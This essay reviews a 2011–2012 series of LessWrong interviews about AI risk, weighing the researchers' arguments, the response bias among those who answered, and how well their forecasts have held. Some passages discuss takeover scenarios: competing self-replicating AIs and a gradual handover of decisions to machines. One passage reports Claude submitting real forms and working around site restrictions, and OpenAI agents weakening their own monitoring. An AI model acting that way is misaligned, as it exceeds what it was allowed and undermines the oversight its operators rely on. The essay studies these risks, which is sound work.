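Ranking AI below another danger doesn't establish how dangerous AI is. If the largest risk is 10%, AI could come second at 9% or at 0.0001%. Cohen's answer also sets aside Kruel's condition that AGI is built, since a civilisation that collapses first will never build it.

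A reader of the third group post complained that experts often treat terrible events as if they were extinction. Nuclear war and global warming would probably leave survivors. Hayes did distinguish the two, writing that global warming might end the present civilisation but not the species. Another reader replied that some people think the death of half of humanity is about as bad as extinction.

The disagreement is therefore partly about values. Burfoot told XiXiDu that he was only about 20 times more concerned about a risk that might kill everyone than about one that might kill a tenth as many people. On that scale, a 10% chance of the smaller disaster is as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction. Someone who shares Burfoot's values and puts extinction from AI at 0.1% can reasonably worry more about that 10% chance of the smaller disaster.

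AI is also hard to separate from the other dangers. Hall thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would be as part of a doomsday device that some military had built as a deterrent, after another military called its bluff. People could disagree about whether to count that as death by AI or by war. Pape noted that people already use AI in war machines.

Plaisted thought nuclear or biological weapons were more likely than intelligent computers to cause disaster, because people would worry enough about the misuse of such computers to take precautions. He may have been right, but if his prediction reassured everyone that somebody else would take precautions, there might not be any.

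### Replacement as the next step in evolution

Loveland did not think it would be a disaster if artificial minds replaced humans. When Kruel asked him to compare AI with other risks, he said he hoped humans would be lucky enough to last until another type of intelligence took over. Quoting his 95% without this remark makes him sound much more frightened than he was.

Loveland's argument assumes that artificial minds will become superior and that superior minds replace inferior ones. The second assumption is doubtful. Humans are far more intelligent than ants and have not replaced them, because the two mostly need different things. But humans have driven many species to extinction by taking their land. The outcome for people would depend on how much machines competed with them for the things people need, which Loveland did not discuss.

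Whether humans turn into artificial beings or lose out to them also matters morally. In the first case, people might choose each change, and some of what they care about could survive. A reader who replied to Özkural pointed out that the first mammals would probably have wished to stay in charge too, and that in a sense they did, though many of their descendants look nothing like them. The comparison is comforting only if the machines are humanity's descendants in a sense people value.

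Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance. He reasoned that any civilisation that doesn't destroy itself will eventually build artificial versions of its own intelligence, partly because living bodies are badly suited to travel between the stars. He thought robots that design their successors would follow their own goals, which would conflict with human ones. He expected the robots to eliminate any built-in laws against harming people.

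Each step of Dyer's argument is plausible, but together they don't justify a probability of 100%. A civilisation could send robots to other stars and keep control at home, or it could agree not to build machines that reproduce. Dyer also assumed that robots would drop the laws protecting people, but Muehlhauser's chess-player argument suggests that a machine with such a law among its final goals would have a reason to pass it on to its successors.

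Gács described how people could lose control to machines without any rebellion. They hand over decisions a little at a time, because doing so is useful and sometimes gives them an advantage over competitors. He illustrated this with a story he had thought up almost forty years earlier. At the start of a third world war, the Soviet and American governments each ask a computer what to do, and each computer tells its government to drop the first bomb on its own military or political headquarters. The Americans ignore the advice, but the more disciplined Soviets obey and win the war, and machines rule from then on.

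In the story, machines gain control because whoever obeys them wins. The machines don't need ambitions for this to happen, so Hayes's argument doesn't apply. The story also doesn't imply extinction. Of the series' arguments for loss of control, this one best fits present events, because people and companies let AI agents act for them to save time or money.

### Whether the survivors decide what is good

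Schmidhuber thought all attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist seemed doomed. In a passage he sent XiXiDu from one of his papers, he imagined someone publishing the code for a practical self-improving AI that accepts any goal. Many users would then give it many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. The AIs would compete for physical resources, and those with the most useful goals would multiply and become dominant. The survivors would decide in hindsight which values had been "good", because only survivors can promote their values.

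Competition of this kind can turn a small advantage into a large one. If one group of AIs grows by 10% a year and another by 9%, then after 500 years the ratio between them has changed by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.09)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 96.

An AI whose goal includes caring for people would grow somewhat more slowly, so in a long enough competition such AIs could lose to others even if they began as the majority.

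One reader agreed with the reasoning but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't concluded that nobody should publish such a dangerous recipe. The reader suspected that academics found this unthinkable. Another saw a contradiction, because Schmidhuber also thought that an AI might become vastly superhuman within hours or days, and the first to do so could take over before it had competitors. A third replied that the world is a big place and that even a very capable AI might run into practical obstacles.

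The argument is a reasonable warning about what could happen if many people can build such machines and nobody restrains them. It doesn't show that this must happen, since governments or a dominant AI might prevent the competition. Developers still disagree about publication, with some releasing models that anyone can adapt and others keeping theirs private.

Schmidhuber's last step, about good values, is a separate claim. He may be right that the survivors will decide how the word "good" is used, but that would not make their values good, just as a dictator does not become a good ruler by killing all his critics.

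### Advice against autonomous agents

Özkural thought the danger came from giving an AI a general, self-centred goal and letting it act alone. Even a machine whose only goal was to learn as much as possible would need more and more computers, so it might absorb the solar system and then expand into the galaxy. He didn't think rules could hold it back, because a machine smarter than all of humanity would create situations the rule-makers had not foreseen. He thought kinder goals were risky too, because a machine that loved life might scan the human species and archive it for later use.

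He therefore advised people not to build fully autonomous agents. A machine can answer scientific questions on request without having a body or acting on its own. In a comment under his interview, he asked who would want a bartender that could solve problems in general relativity while cleaning glasses. He accepted semi-autonomous machines for special tasks, with practical tests of whether they obeyed the law.

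A reader replied that having a human supervise every decision would be too slow. Orseau agreed with Özkural that a question-answering system was the safest AI he could think of, provided it could not act, even by asking questions of its own. But such a system could not learn by itself, so it might not become as intelligent as people wanted.

Companies have not followed Özkural's advice, which would have been costly. They now sell agents because customers want AI that does things for them. Their choice does not refute his argument. Southern reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, which gives some support to Özkural's doubts about rules. But he was writing about a machine smarter than all of humanity, and these incidents involved much weaker systems.

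### Research without a safety case

Loosemore called it "absolutely essential" to make AI friendly before building one that could radically modify itself but, unusually, did not think this would be difficult. He thought the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, saw it as impossible only because they were fixated on the wrong kind of AI. He believed the right kind was close in design to the human mind.

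Later evidence has weakened his claim that other designs are too unintelligent to be dangerous. The most capable general systems are large neural networks that developers train on data, not models of human psychology, and their makers can't reliably verify their motives. ABC News reports that OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for why its agents had weakened their monitoring. A human-like design would not have guaranteed safety either, since people with ordinary human motives have done terrible things when they had enough power.

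Korb made the strongest demand for safety of any respondent. He called research on the risks the key issue in the ethics of AI, and said that without a good case for going ahead, work on AI might have to stop. This is similar to what engineers call a "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Korb still thought people had every prospect of building an AI that behaved reasonably, if they could build one at all.

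Wang thought that the burden of proof lay on those who wanted AI research to slow down. In his debate with Muehlhauser, he said that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to do so, and that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether he would also support research into making bird flu more deadly to humans. Wang did not address the comparison. Gács's objection to stopping was more practical. He told Kruel that governments can regulate research on infectious bacteria, but that AI is not a separate development they could control in the same way.

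Korb allowed one exception that could undo his rule. He said a good case for continuing might depend partly on unethical projects being under way and likely to succeed. This makes sense if a careful team can succeed first and prevent the harm. In early 2012 Korb believed no project was near success, so the exception did not yet apply. Now any company that considers its rivals less careful can use the exception to justify continuing, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

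## How to count refusals, dismissals and silence

All of the reasons above come from the minority of people Kruel emailed who let him publish their views. In June 2011, posting as XiXiDu, he wrote below Schmidhuber's answers that most of the experts he had contacted had not yet responded. A few had replied but asked him not to publish what they said.

That winter Kruel told a reader that he was writing to every computer scientist and AI researcher, "many hundreds" of them. He also planned to ask the team behind Watson, several companies and DARPA, the US military's research agency. These were plans, and he still had many people to write to. Neither the LessWrong index nor the AI Impacts summary gives the number of emails he sent, so nobody can work out a response rate from them.

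Not everyone missing from the index refused to answer. Kruel crossed Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison off his list after finding that Hibbard had already published his views on AI risk and debated them with Yudkowsky. Daniel Burfoot answered the questions in a comment, so he isn't among the thirty-six.

Minsky may have been too busy to reply, or he may never have seen the email. His silence doesn't show contempt for the subject, since he came up with the example of the AI and the Riemann hypothesis himself.

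### The anonymous replies

Kruel ended the first group post with eleven replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. He left out their names. Sorted by the main reason each person gave, they look like this:

| Main reason | Replies | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Outside their field | 3 | One was "a roboticist and not a futurist", one felt too poorly informed, and one suggested a colleague |
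| Too complicated for a short answer | 3 | One would have had to write "a little essay" |
| Employer's policy | 1 | The company that had bought this person's firm did not allow it |
| Unwilling to answer in public | 1 | This person did not feel comfortable with a public audience |
| No meaningful answer possible | 1 | No further explanation |
| Speculation is a waste of time | 1 | The subject was best left to science fiction writers |
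| None given | 1 | "sorry no reply for such questions" |

Only the person who called speculation a waste of time was plainly dismissive, and even they didn't say that advanced AI would be safe. They thought the field was stuck and needed a breakthrough from someone comparable to Newton or Einstein. They doubted whether anyone would build an AGI, which Kruel had taken for granted when he asked about extinction.

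Two of the people who found the questions too complicated still commented on the ideas behind them. One doubted that a human-level AI would be much better than people at making itself smarter, because many humans had worked on AI for a long time without producing the equivalent of a single human. This is an argument against rapid self-improvement, similar to Uther's point about research labs, but it leaves the extinction question open. The other called a "provably friendly" system a meaningless idea, and several named respondents also objected to that wording.

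The person whose employer had forbidden them to answer called the questions interesting and looked forward to the results. A reader suggested asking such people to write their answers down privately and send them in years later, or once they had changed jobs. This would have recorded their 2011 opinions before hindsight could change them.

One of the three who cited a lack of expertise was a "great supporter" of asking well-informed people for probabilities, but did not feel well informed enough to answer. The same person offered to be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". If people who know the limits of their knowledge tend to decline, the published answers will look more confident than the field was.

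It is hard to guess what people would have said in private. A worried researcher might have kept quiet to avoid looking like a crank, and one who thought the subject was nonsense might have claimed not to know out of politeness. One reader thought researchers would also play down their concern in public answers. The reader wrote that a researcher talking to a journalist would want to say that nobody in the field was worried, show off a dancing robot and ask for more funding. If that is right, even the published answers understate concern, but the reader was only imagining how researchers think.

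The Schmidhuber post has four more anonymous replies, which XiXiDu paraphrased, so their tone may be partly his.

- One expert thought that risks from AI had to be taken seriously and that an AI could in principle take over the world, though AI posed no threat yet.
- A second thought the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was unlikely in the foreseeable future. This person found the Singularity Institute's people thoughtful but naive about how thinking works.
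- A third said that some people held much stronger opinions than current knowledge justified.
- The fourth worried most about dependence. People were already losing the ability to navigate with maps because of GPS, and might lose far more important abilities by letting AI solve their problems.

Of the fifteen people across both posts, one said the risk deserved to be taken seriously. Two were dismissive; one called speculation a waste of time, and the other thought the Institute naive. The other twelve did not say enough to place them on either side. Counting all fifteen as sceptics therefore misclassifies at least one person and assumes the views of twelve others.

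### Rude answers and missing numbers

Hayes's reply that the idea of extinction was "ludicrous" counts as an answer, because he gave a probability of zero and defended his general view with the argument about the unworldly boffin. He refused to answer the question about dates because he shared Uther's objection to a single scale of intelligence. Since one email can contain both an answer and a refusal, anyone tallying the series should count question by question.

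Bentley told Kruel that his pot plant was more likely to take over the world than a self-aware AI. The joke clearly shows that he thought the probability was very low. Counting Bentley and Hayes as refusals because they were rude would remove two of the firmest sceptics and make the respondents as a group look more worried than they were.

The opposite mistake is to treat a missing number as a zero. Ten of the 28 people interviewed on LessWrong gave no probability of extinction, and several of them thought the danger was real. Wang told Kruel that it made little sense to talk about probability in this case, unless the word lost all its mathematical meaning. But he also wrote that AI, like other major scientific results, could lead to human extinction. Plaisted had been asking himself similar questions for a long time and was surprised that people were not more concerned, though he was not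 yet worried himself because the problems of AI still seemed so difficult.

### Alan Bundy's objection to the assumptions

Alan Bundy, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who works on automated reasoning, is the hardest respondent to classify. He was happy for Kruel to publish his reply, but Kruel noted that he had not answered the questions directly. Bundy explained that questions like these made him want to start with the assumptions behind them. He had often debated the subject in public with Kevin Warwick, an academic who had popularised the fear of intelligent machines.

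Bundy (2017) sets out his case at length in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*. Like Uther and Hayes, he rejects a single scale of intelligence, arguing that AI systems tend to have a great deal of one kind of intelligence and none of the others. Deep Blue, for example, could beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Bundy accepts that general AI is possible in principle, but he has lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

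Bundy worried that people would trust machines with tasks the machines are incompetent at. People see a machine do one difficult thing well and assume that it must be clever in other ways. A medical program, for instance, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was not built to recognise. Bundy wanted designers to make systems that detect when a problem is beyond their abilities and warn the user.

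He thought such machines endangered individuals but not humanity, except that a stupid machine could threaten everyone if people let it launch weapons of mass destruction on its own. In the 1980s he was among the computer scientists who opposed Ronald Reagan's plan to destroy Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to fire within seconds of a launch, leaving no time for a human to check the alarm. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese, and people had prevented a retaliation.

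Bundy therefore saw a way for AI to cause a catastrophe, similar to Hall's doomsday device. Kruel's extinction question doesn't cover it, because a missile-defence computer is not a self-modifying AGI. The fairest label for Bundy's reply is "answered, no estimate". It would be wrong to record that he saw no risk. It would also be wrong to enter a low number for him, because he never estimated how dangerous a general AI would be.

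When Bundy's article came out, a reply in Communications of the ACM, which had published it, called his view "too limited" and said that four successful systems did not represent the whole field. That criticism is much stronger now that a single model can write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine. Bundy expected AI systems' areas of competence to widen only gradually, but his warning about misplaced trust doesn't depend on that forecast. It applies at least as well to systems that sound competent about everything.

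### How far the silent could change the result

Suppose that Kruel sent 400 emails and that all 36 published respondents were among the people he wrote to. The figure of 400 is an assumption, chosen to fit "many hundreds". Suppose also that 12 of the 36 take the risk seriously, in the sense that they want substantial work on it now. That leaves 364 people whose views are unknown. If a share *s* of them take the risk seriously, the share among everyone he emailed is

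(12 + 364*s*) / 400.

| Share of the 364 who take the risk seriously | Share of all 400 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 33%, the same as among the 36 | 33% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 100% | 94% |

The share of people Kruel emailed who took the risk seriously could be anything from 3% to 94%. The gap is 91 percentage points because 364 of the 400 people he emailed are not among the published respondents, and it stays the same whatever the 36 published respondents thought. If none of them took the risk seriously, the range would be 0% to 91%, and if all of them did, it would be 9% to 100%. Counting the three anonymous replies that reveal a view would narrow the gap by less than one point. For 36 answers to narrow it to 50 points, Kruel would have had to email no more than 72 people.

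A conventional margin of error doesn't account for this problem. For 12 people out of 36, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 49%, but it assumes that the 36 were a random sample of the people Kruel emailed, when those people chose whether to answer.

The extremes are unrealistic, since 364 researchers would hardly all agree. Narrowing the range requires evidence about how people who answer such questions differ from people who don't. Müller and Bostrom (2016) provide a little in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups to fill in a short online questionnaire. They sent up to two reminders and received 170 responses, or 31%. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would exist, and to give the probability that the long-run effect would be an existential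 catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Average probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on general AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The groups that answered most readily were also the most worried. Because they supplied two-thirds of the responses, they pulled the overall average up to 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited gives

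(111 × 24 + 88 × 18 + 100 × 8 + 250 × 6) / 549 ≈ 12%.

This correction assumes that the people in each group who didn't answer thought like those who did. If worried people within each group were also more likely to answer, even 12% is too high.

The pattern doesn't show that worry makes people answer, because people in the first two groups also knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and they assumed that most people in the other groups had never heard of them. Kruel was a stranger to nearly everyone he wrote to. His assumed response rate of 9% is close to that of the Greek association, whose members received the request through a mailing list.

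Self-selection can have a large effect when people take part because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at an event at Harvard gave a median probability of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, but also to different wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Kruel's respondents were less self-selected than that audience, since he approached most of them first, and a few seem to have replied mainly to say that the questions were silly. The people who ignored him were probably somewhat less interested in AI risk than those who answered, but how much less worried they were is unknown.

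### Whether the emails put researchers off

Some of Kruel's critics thought that researchers who didn't reply might have been left with a bad impression of the subject. After reading Schmidhuber's answers, Kruel offered to send him another question and guessed that at worst Schmidhuber would reply that he had no time. One reader answered that Schmidhuber might close his mind to the subject. Shulman, who had warned about unsolicited emails from laymen, pointed out that a short message can't convey much of the argument or establish that its sender is credible. If the message is a researcher's first contact with the idea, the bad impression may last.

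A reader of the second group post made a similar criticism. This reader saw some value in learning what researchers thought, but feared that the questions would mainly make the next researcher less receptive to serious arguments. The reader advised condensing four of the questions and thinking harder between rounds.

The harshest criticism came in a later argument on the forum, from someone who supported making researchers aware of the risk. This critic said that Kruel did not understand the Singularity Institute's claims, that his writing style looked "crankish", and that he could hardly have found a better way to prejudice researchers than his "wacky letter". The critic had also heard that the Institute was quietly approaching some of the more influential groups itself.

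Kruel replied that he had never claimed to represent the Institute, and that Muehlhauser, its director, had included the interviews in a list of useful things for volunteers to do. Kruel thought nobody could ask many researchers about this without sounding a bit wacky. He saw the alternatives as telling them to read Yudkowsky's essays, which they had no reason to do, or asking nobody and taking Yudkowsky's word for it. This is a fair defence of asking, but it doesn't excuse the faults in his questions, and he could have asked fewer and better ones.

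His main argument for writing to so many people was that nobody knew who would have the insight that made AI dangerous. People who had heard of the risk might think twice when they noticed something dramatic, and they might mention it to their students and colleagues. He said one professor had told him that the subject was important and that he would now research it. Another person called the questions extremely important and promised to work out some answers. Nilsson, who had looked at LessWrong after hearing from Kruel, called its goals "extremely important" and hoped to stay in touch. Some recipients were already familiar with the subject, including one who knew the Institute's work and was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips.

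IIIM publicised its own researcher's interview, so the institute was evidently not embarrassed by it. But in its notice, IIIM said the interview had helped dispel concerns about AI, which is not the kind of awareness Kruel hoped to raise.

Respondents showed the clearest signs of irritation over readers' comments, which they could see. Under the first group post, one reader called Hayes the most clueless of the three, and another dismissed him as an arrogant "semantic web expert". Hayes then emailed Kruel again to say that general AI had achieved nothing as far as he could tell, and that he suspected it existed as a separate field only because most experts did not find the "more hysterical" predictions plausible. Under the second group post, one person joked about deciding not to publish anything after seeing the comments, and another wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

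A reader responded by asking Kruel to discourage negative comments unless they added something new. Under the third group post, another complained that commenters were uncharitable to people who almost certainly knew more than they did about technical questions. Kruel could not control what readers wrote, but he had chosen where to publish, and he might have kept more goodwill by closing comments on the interviews.

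Neither side could measure the overall effect. The one professor Kruel mentioned is a real gain if he did go on to study the risk, but Kruel didn't name him. Researchers annoyed by the email could delete it and had little reason to write back and say so.

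## How to check the respondents' forecasts against events

The extinction estimates are almost impossible to score. Suppose someone builds the kind of AI that Kruel asked about and humans still exist in 2112. Nilsson's estimate implies a probability of about 99.99% for that outcome, and Gács's implies 99%, so it would favour Nilsson's by a factor of only 1.01. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the estimates. But many respondents also gave dates for human-level AI or named achievements that would show it was close, and readers can already check some of these.

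### The dates

AI Impacts counts twenty respondents who gave a year for each of three probabilities of human-level AI. The median years, from a spreadsheet of Luke Muehlhauser's, were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Each median is calculated separately, so the three together may not match any one person's forecast.

They also leave out people who wouldn't name three years, several of whom expected a long wait. Pape thought human-level AI would take at least several hundred years. Loveland gave a 50% chance of full replacements for humans within about a century and a 90% chance within two centuries. Gács gave only a 90% date, at least 80 years away. Adding three late answers to the twenty would move the median 50% date from midway between the tenth and eleventh answers to the twelfth answer.

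The table shows eleven of the full forecasts, including the earliest and the latest.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Özkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
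| Finin (who gave 20, 100 and 200 years) | about 2032 | about 2112 | about 2212 |
| Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

The seven people from Loosemore to Orseau all worked on general AI or wrote about it, and all gave even odds by 2032. None of the other four gave even odds for any year before 2050. The medians therefore depend heavily on how many people from each group Kruel reached.

The forecasts also differ in how easily events can contradict them. Orseau's 10% and 90% years are 83 years apart, while Loosemore's are ten years apart. A reader of the fourth group post thought the answers should resemble a log-normal distribution, in which the wait grows by the same factor from the 10% year to the 50% year as from the 50% year to the 90% year. Counting from 2012, Nilsson's waits are 18, 38 and 88 years, which gives factors of 2.1 and 2.3. Loosemore's are 3, 8 and 13 years, which gives factors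 of 2.7 and 1.6 and leaves much less room for delay than a log-normal distribution would.

Readers can check parts of Özkural's forecast separately. He thought training would be the most expensive part of building an AI, and his optimistic guess was that teaching it one basic science would take ten years and $10 million. He was right about the importance of training, but developers now train their largest models in months, for far more than $10 million, because they run thousands of processors at once. Özkural had compared training to a human education, which can't be sped up that way.

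### What a single outcome can show

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. Twenty forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't show whether things that respondents called 50% likely happen half the time, because all twenty concern a single event, which may never happen.

A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another if they gave it different probabilities. Loosemore gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would not exist by the end of 2025, and Korb gave more than 90%. If it did not exist by then, as most people would say, a reader who had trusted both equally should now trust Korb at least nine times as much as Loosemore.

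Later events could reverse much of that, for example if human-level AI arrives in 2028. If each person's probability is spread evenly over the years they named, Özkural gave 2028 a probability of 8% (40% over the five years from 2026 to 2030), and Korb gave it about 0.3% (10% over the 38 years up to 2050). Loosemore had only 10% left for everything after 2025, which is 0.5% a year if spread over the next twenty years. He would do barely better than Korb because he was too sure that AI would arrive by 2025, even though his 50% year would be off by only eight years and Korb's by 172.

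Checking the forecasts requires agreement on whether human-level AI exists. Kruel's final definition covers science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and it allows the AI's abilities to be uneven. In late 2026 the case that AI meets this definition is strong for mathematics and programming, but weaker for science and engineering, which often involve laboratories and physical machines. Gács thought there would never be a clear answer, writing that "the victory will never have to be acknowledged". He expected machines to develop as aids to people instead of direct competitors, and he expected people to decide that whatever tasks the machines took over were not worthy of humans.

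Kruel asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. There has since been a pandemic and a major war in Europe, but neither halted AI research, so respondents can't easily blame a catastrophe for a missed date.

### Tests of language

Until January 2012, Kruel also asked respondents for a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Levesque named reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Finin chose a "well constructed, open ended" Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Loveland suggested a "pure" learning program that won at *Jeopardy!*, but put three question marks after his answer.

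Dyer, who had spent decades on programs that understand stories, explained why Watson's victory did not count as comprehension. Given a clue that mentioned Kitty Hawk and called for a person, Watson could search for people mentioned alongside Kitty Hawk and come up with the Wright brothers. It could not read a child's story and say what the characters wanted or why they acted as they did. It also could not explain how walking differs from dancing.

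Current language models do all of this routinely. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, a US university entrance exam. Judged by exam results, AI had passed Levesque's milestone by then. Five years from that date is March 2028, so his forecast is still open.

Levesque wanted more than exam marks, and at about the time of the interview he was proposing a test built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Readers know that "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of the original examples right. Researchers then argued about whether the models understood the sentences or had only learned patterns in their training text.

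It is harder to tell whether Finin's milestone has been reached. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular persona. GPT-4.5 passed, but a five-minute chat with an ordinary judge is an easy version of the test. Finin's phrase "well constructed" could reasonably mean a test with hours of questioning by experts.

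The easy version is enough to check Loveland's forecast that a machine would pass the test "in its simplest form" in perhaps 20 years, or around 2032. It took about 13 years, so his forecast was too late, although he had warned that experts usually expect things too early because they fail to see the obstacles.

Language models have also met his *Jeopardy!* milestone in substance, even if no one ever stages the match. They learn facts and phrasing from text, and nobody writes rules for them about how to parse a clue. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, but this is learning too, so the models still count as "pure" learners.

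Anderson made the boldest forecast about language, and it has held up rather well. She gave a 10% chance by 2014, 50% by 2018 and 90% by 2022 that a program would truly understand a human language as well as a 14-year-old does. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. She predicted that such a system would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors now value the leading AI companies at that much or more. She also expected machines to understand everyday language years before they could do science, which is roughly what happened. However, she used "understand" in a strict sense, and anyone who thinks language models don't understand in that sense can judge her forecast wrong.

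The milestones the respondents named were less informative than they hoped. Cohen was "quite sure" that anything able to read and understand what it read would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. Models have done well on reading tests for years without surpassing people that quickly. Either they don't understand what they read in Cohen's sense, or understanding text doesn't lead to other abilities the way he expected.

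Other respondents declined to name a milestone. Hayes said that AI had none, only slow and steady progress with no "magic bullets". Bentley thought the necessary advances were too many to describe, and Plaisted thought the answer depended on how many different abilities worked together. Nilsson didn't believe in a single milestone, but he named Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins as people whose work on learning in deep networks was on the right track. Within a year, Hinton and two of his students had won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Nilsson was less accurate about the method, because he expected probabilistic models of the brain's cortex and the winning network was not one.

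### Robots and jobs

Pape said he would be impressed if a team of robots beat professional footballers. No team has, and RoboCup, the main robot football competition, has long aimed for robots to beat the human world champions by 2050. Pape didn't say that human-level AI would follow within five years of such a win, so the milestone shows what he thought was difficult but can't be used to date human-level AI.

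Rohrer's milestone was a robot that could learn from experience in a complex and unstructured environment. He thought such a robot might mean that human-level AI was 20 years away. Robots can now do this to a limited extent, but a milestone expected 20 years ahead of human-level AI is little use for checking a forecast that gives it a 50% chance by 2052.

Hayes and Cohen expected self-driving cars to become better drivers than people, and they appear to have been right. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. It reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places.

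Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which AI would pass if it could do 80% of human jobs. This is the most useful of the respondents' standards, because it measures what machines can do for an employer and avoids the word "intelligence". Nilsson gave AI a 10% chance of passing by 2030.

The nearest current measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

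A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI is halfway to Nilsson's 80%. The index covers only work that people can do at a computer and send to a client. Suppose that 40% of all jobs are like that, and that success on freelance projects carries over to them exactly. AI could then do

0.40 × 0.413 ≈ 17%

of jobs. Even a perfect score on the index would bring the total only to 40%, so AI can't pass Nilsson's test without capable robots as well. A job also involves more than a series of finished projects. Someone has to work out what the client wants and notice when the plan is going wrong.

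Whether AI can do 80% of jobs depends on how one counts them. A reader of the second group post asked whether flossing horses' teeth, if even one person did it for a living, should count as much as a job with millions of workers. Weighting jobs by their number of workers avoids that problem. But as machines take over some jobs, people move into those that machines can't do, so the share that AI can do may stay below 80% however capable it becomes. Using the list of jobs as it stood in 2012 would make the test fairer.

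Loveland expected automation to leave more people permanently unemployed after each recession, with weaker recoveries. The next American recession came in 2020, and his forecast failed this first test: by early 2023 unemployment had fallen to 3.4%, the lowest rate in more than fifty years. But capable language models had hardly reached workplaces by then, so the next recession will be a better test.

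### Gowers and mathematics

Mathematics is the field in Kruel's definition where progress is easiest to judge, because a proof is either right or wrong. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, was trying to automate mathematics. In April 2013 he wrote on his blog that he and Mohan Ganesalingam, a computer scientist and linguist, had produced their first program after three years of work. He called it "rather rudimentary", and it could solve only some of the problems that mathematicians consider routine.

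A LessWrong contributor took this as evidence that general AI had made no meaningful progress. They would have changed their mind if a program could find proofs of the Sylow theorems, standard results in algebra whose proofs are short but ingenious. A commenter went further and expected mathematicians' ingenuity to be one of the last abilities machines would acquire before human-level AI.

Gowers was more optimistic. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he said he believed computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades". The obstacle he discussed was the number of possibilities. If there are ten plausible moves at each step, a 30-step proof is one of 10³⁰ sequences, far too many to try. A mathematician who can usually narrow the ten moves to two has only 2³⁰ sequences to try, or about a billion. Gowers wanted to find out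 how people do this so that he could teach it to computers.

Progress then came faster than Gowers had expected. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, came close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Epoch AI quotes him calling its abilities "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". More recently, in *What impact will AI have on mathematics over the next few years?*, he listed "producing entire proofs unaided" among the things AI had already done.

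He still thinks AI searches differently from people. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he points out that mathematicians don't publish their dead ends, so models have almost no record of which ideas people abandoned or why. A system fast enough to try everything also gains little from learning what to ignore. He suggests penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends.

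As a test, Gowers also wants a model to produce a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem takes the points in *n* dimensions whose coordinates each have one of three values, and asks how many one can choose with no three in a line. There are 3ⁿ points altogether, and for decades the best upper limits were only slightly below that. The 2016 proof lowered the limit to roughly 2.756ⁿ in a few pages, using a method Gowers had never considered trying.

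In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) later described how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days. That work translated an existing proof into a form a computer can check, so it is weak evidence that AI can find new ones. The Riemann proof is much stronger evidence for Gowers's 2017 forecast, and it came nine years later rather than several decades. It may still fail his cap-set test, which depends on how surprising the method is, not how famous the theorem is.

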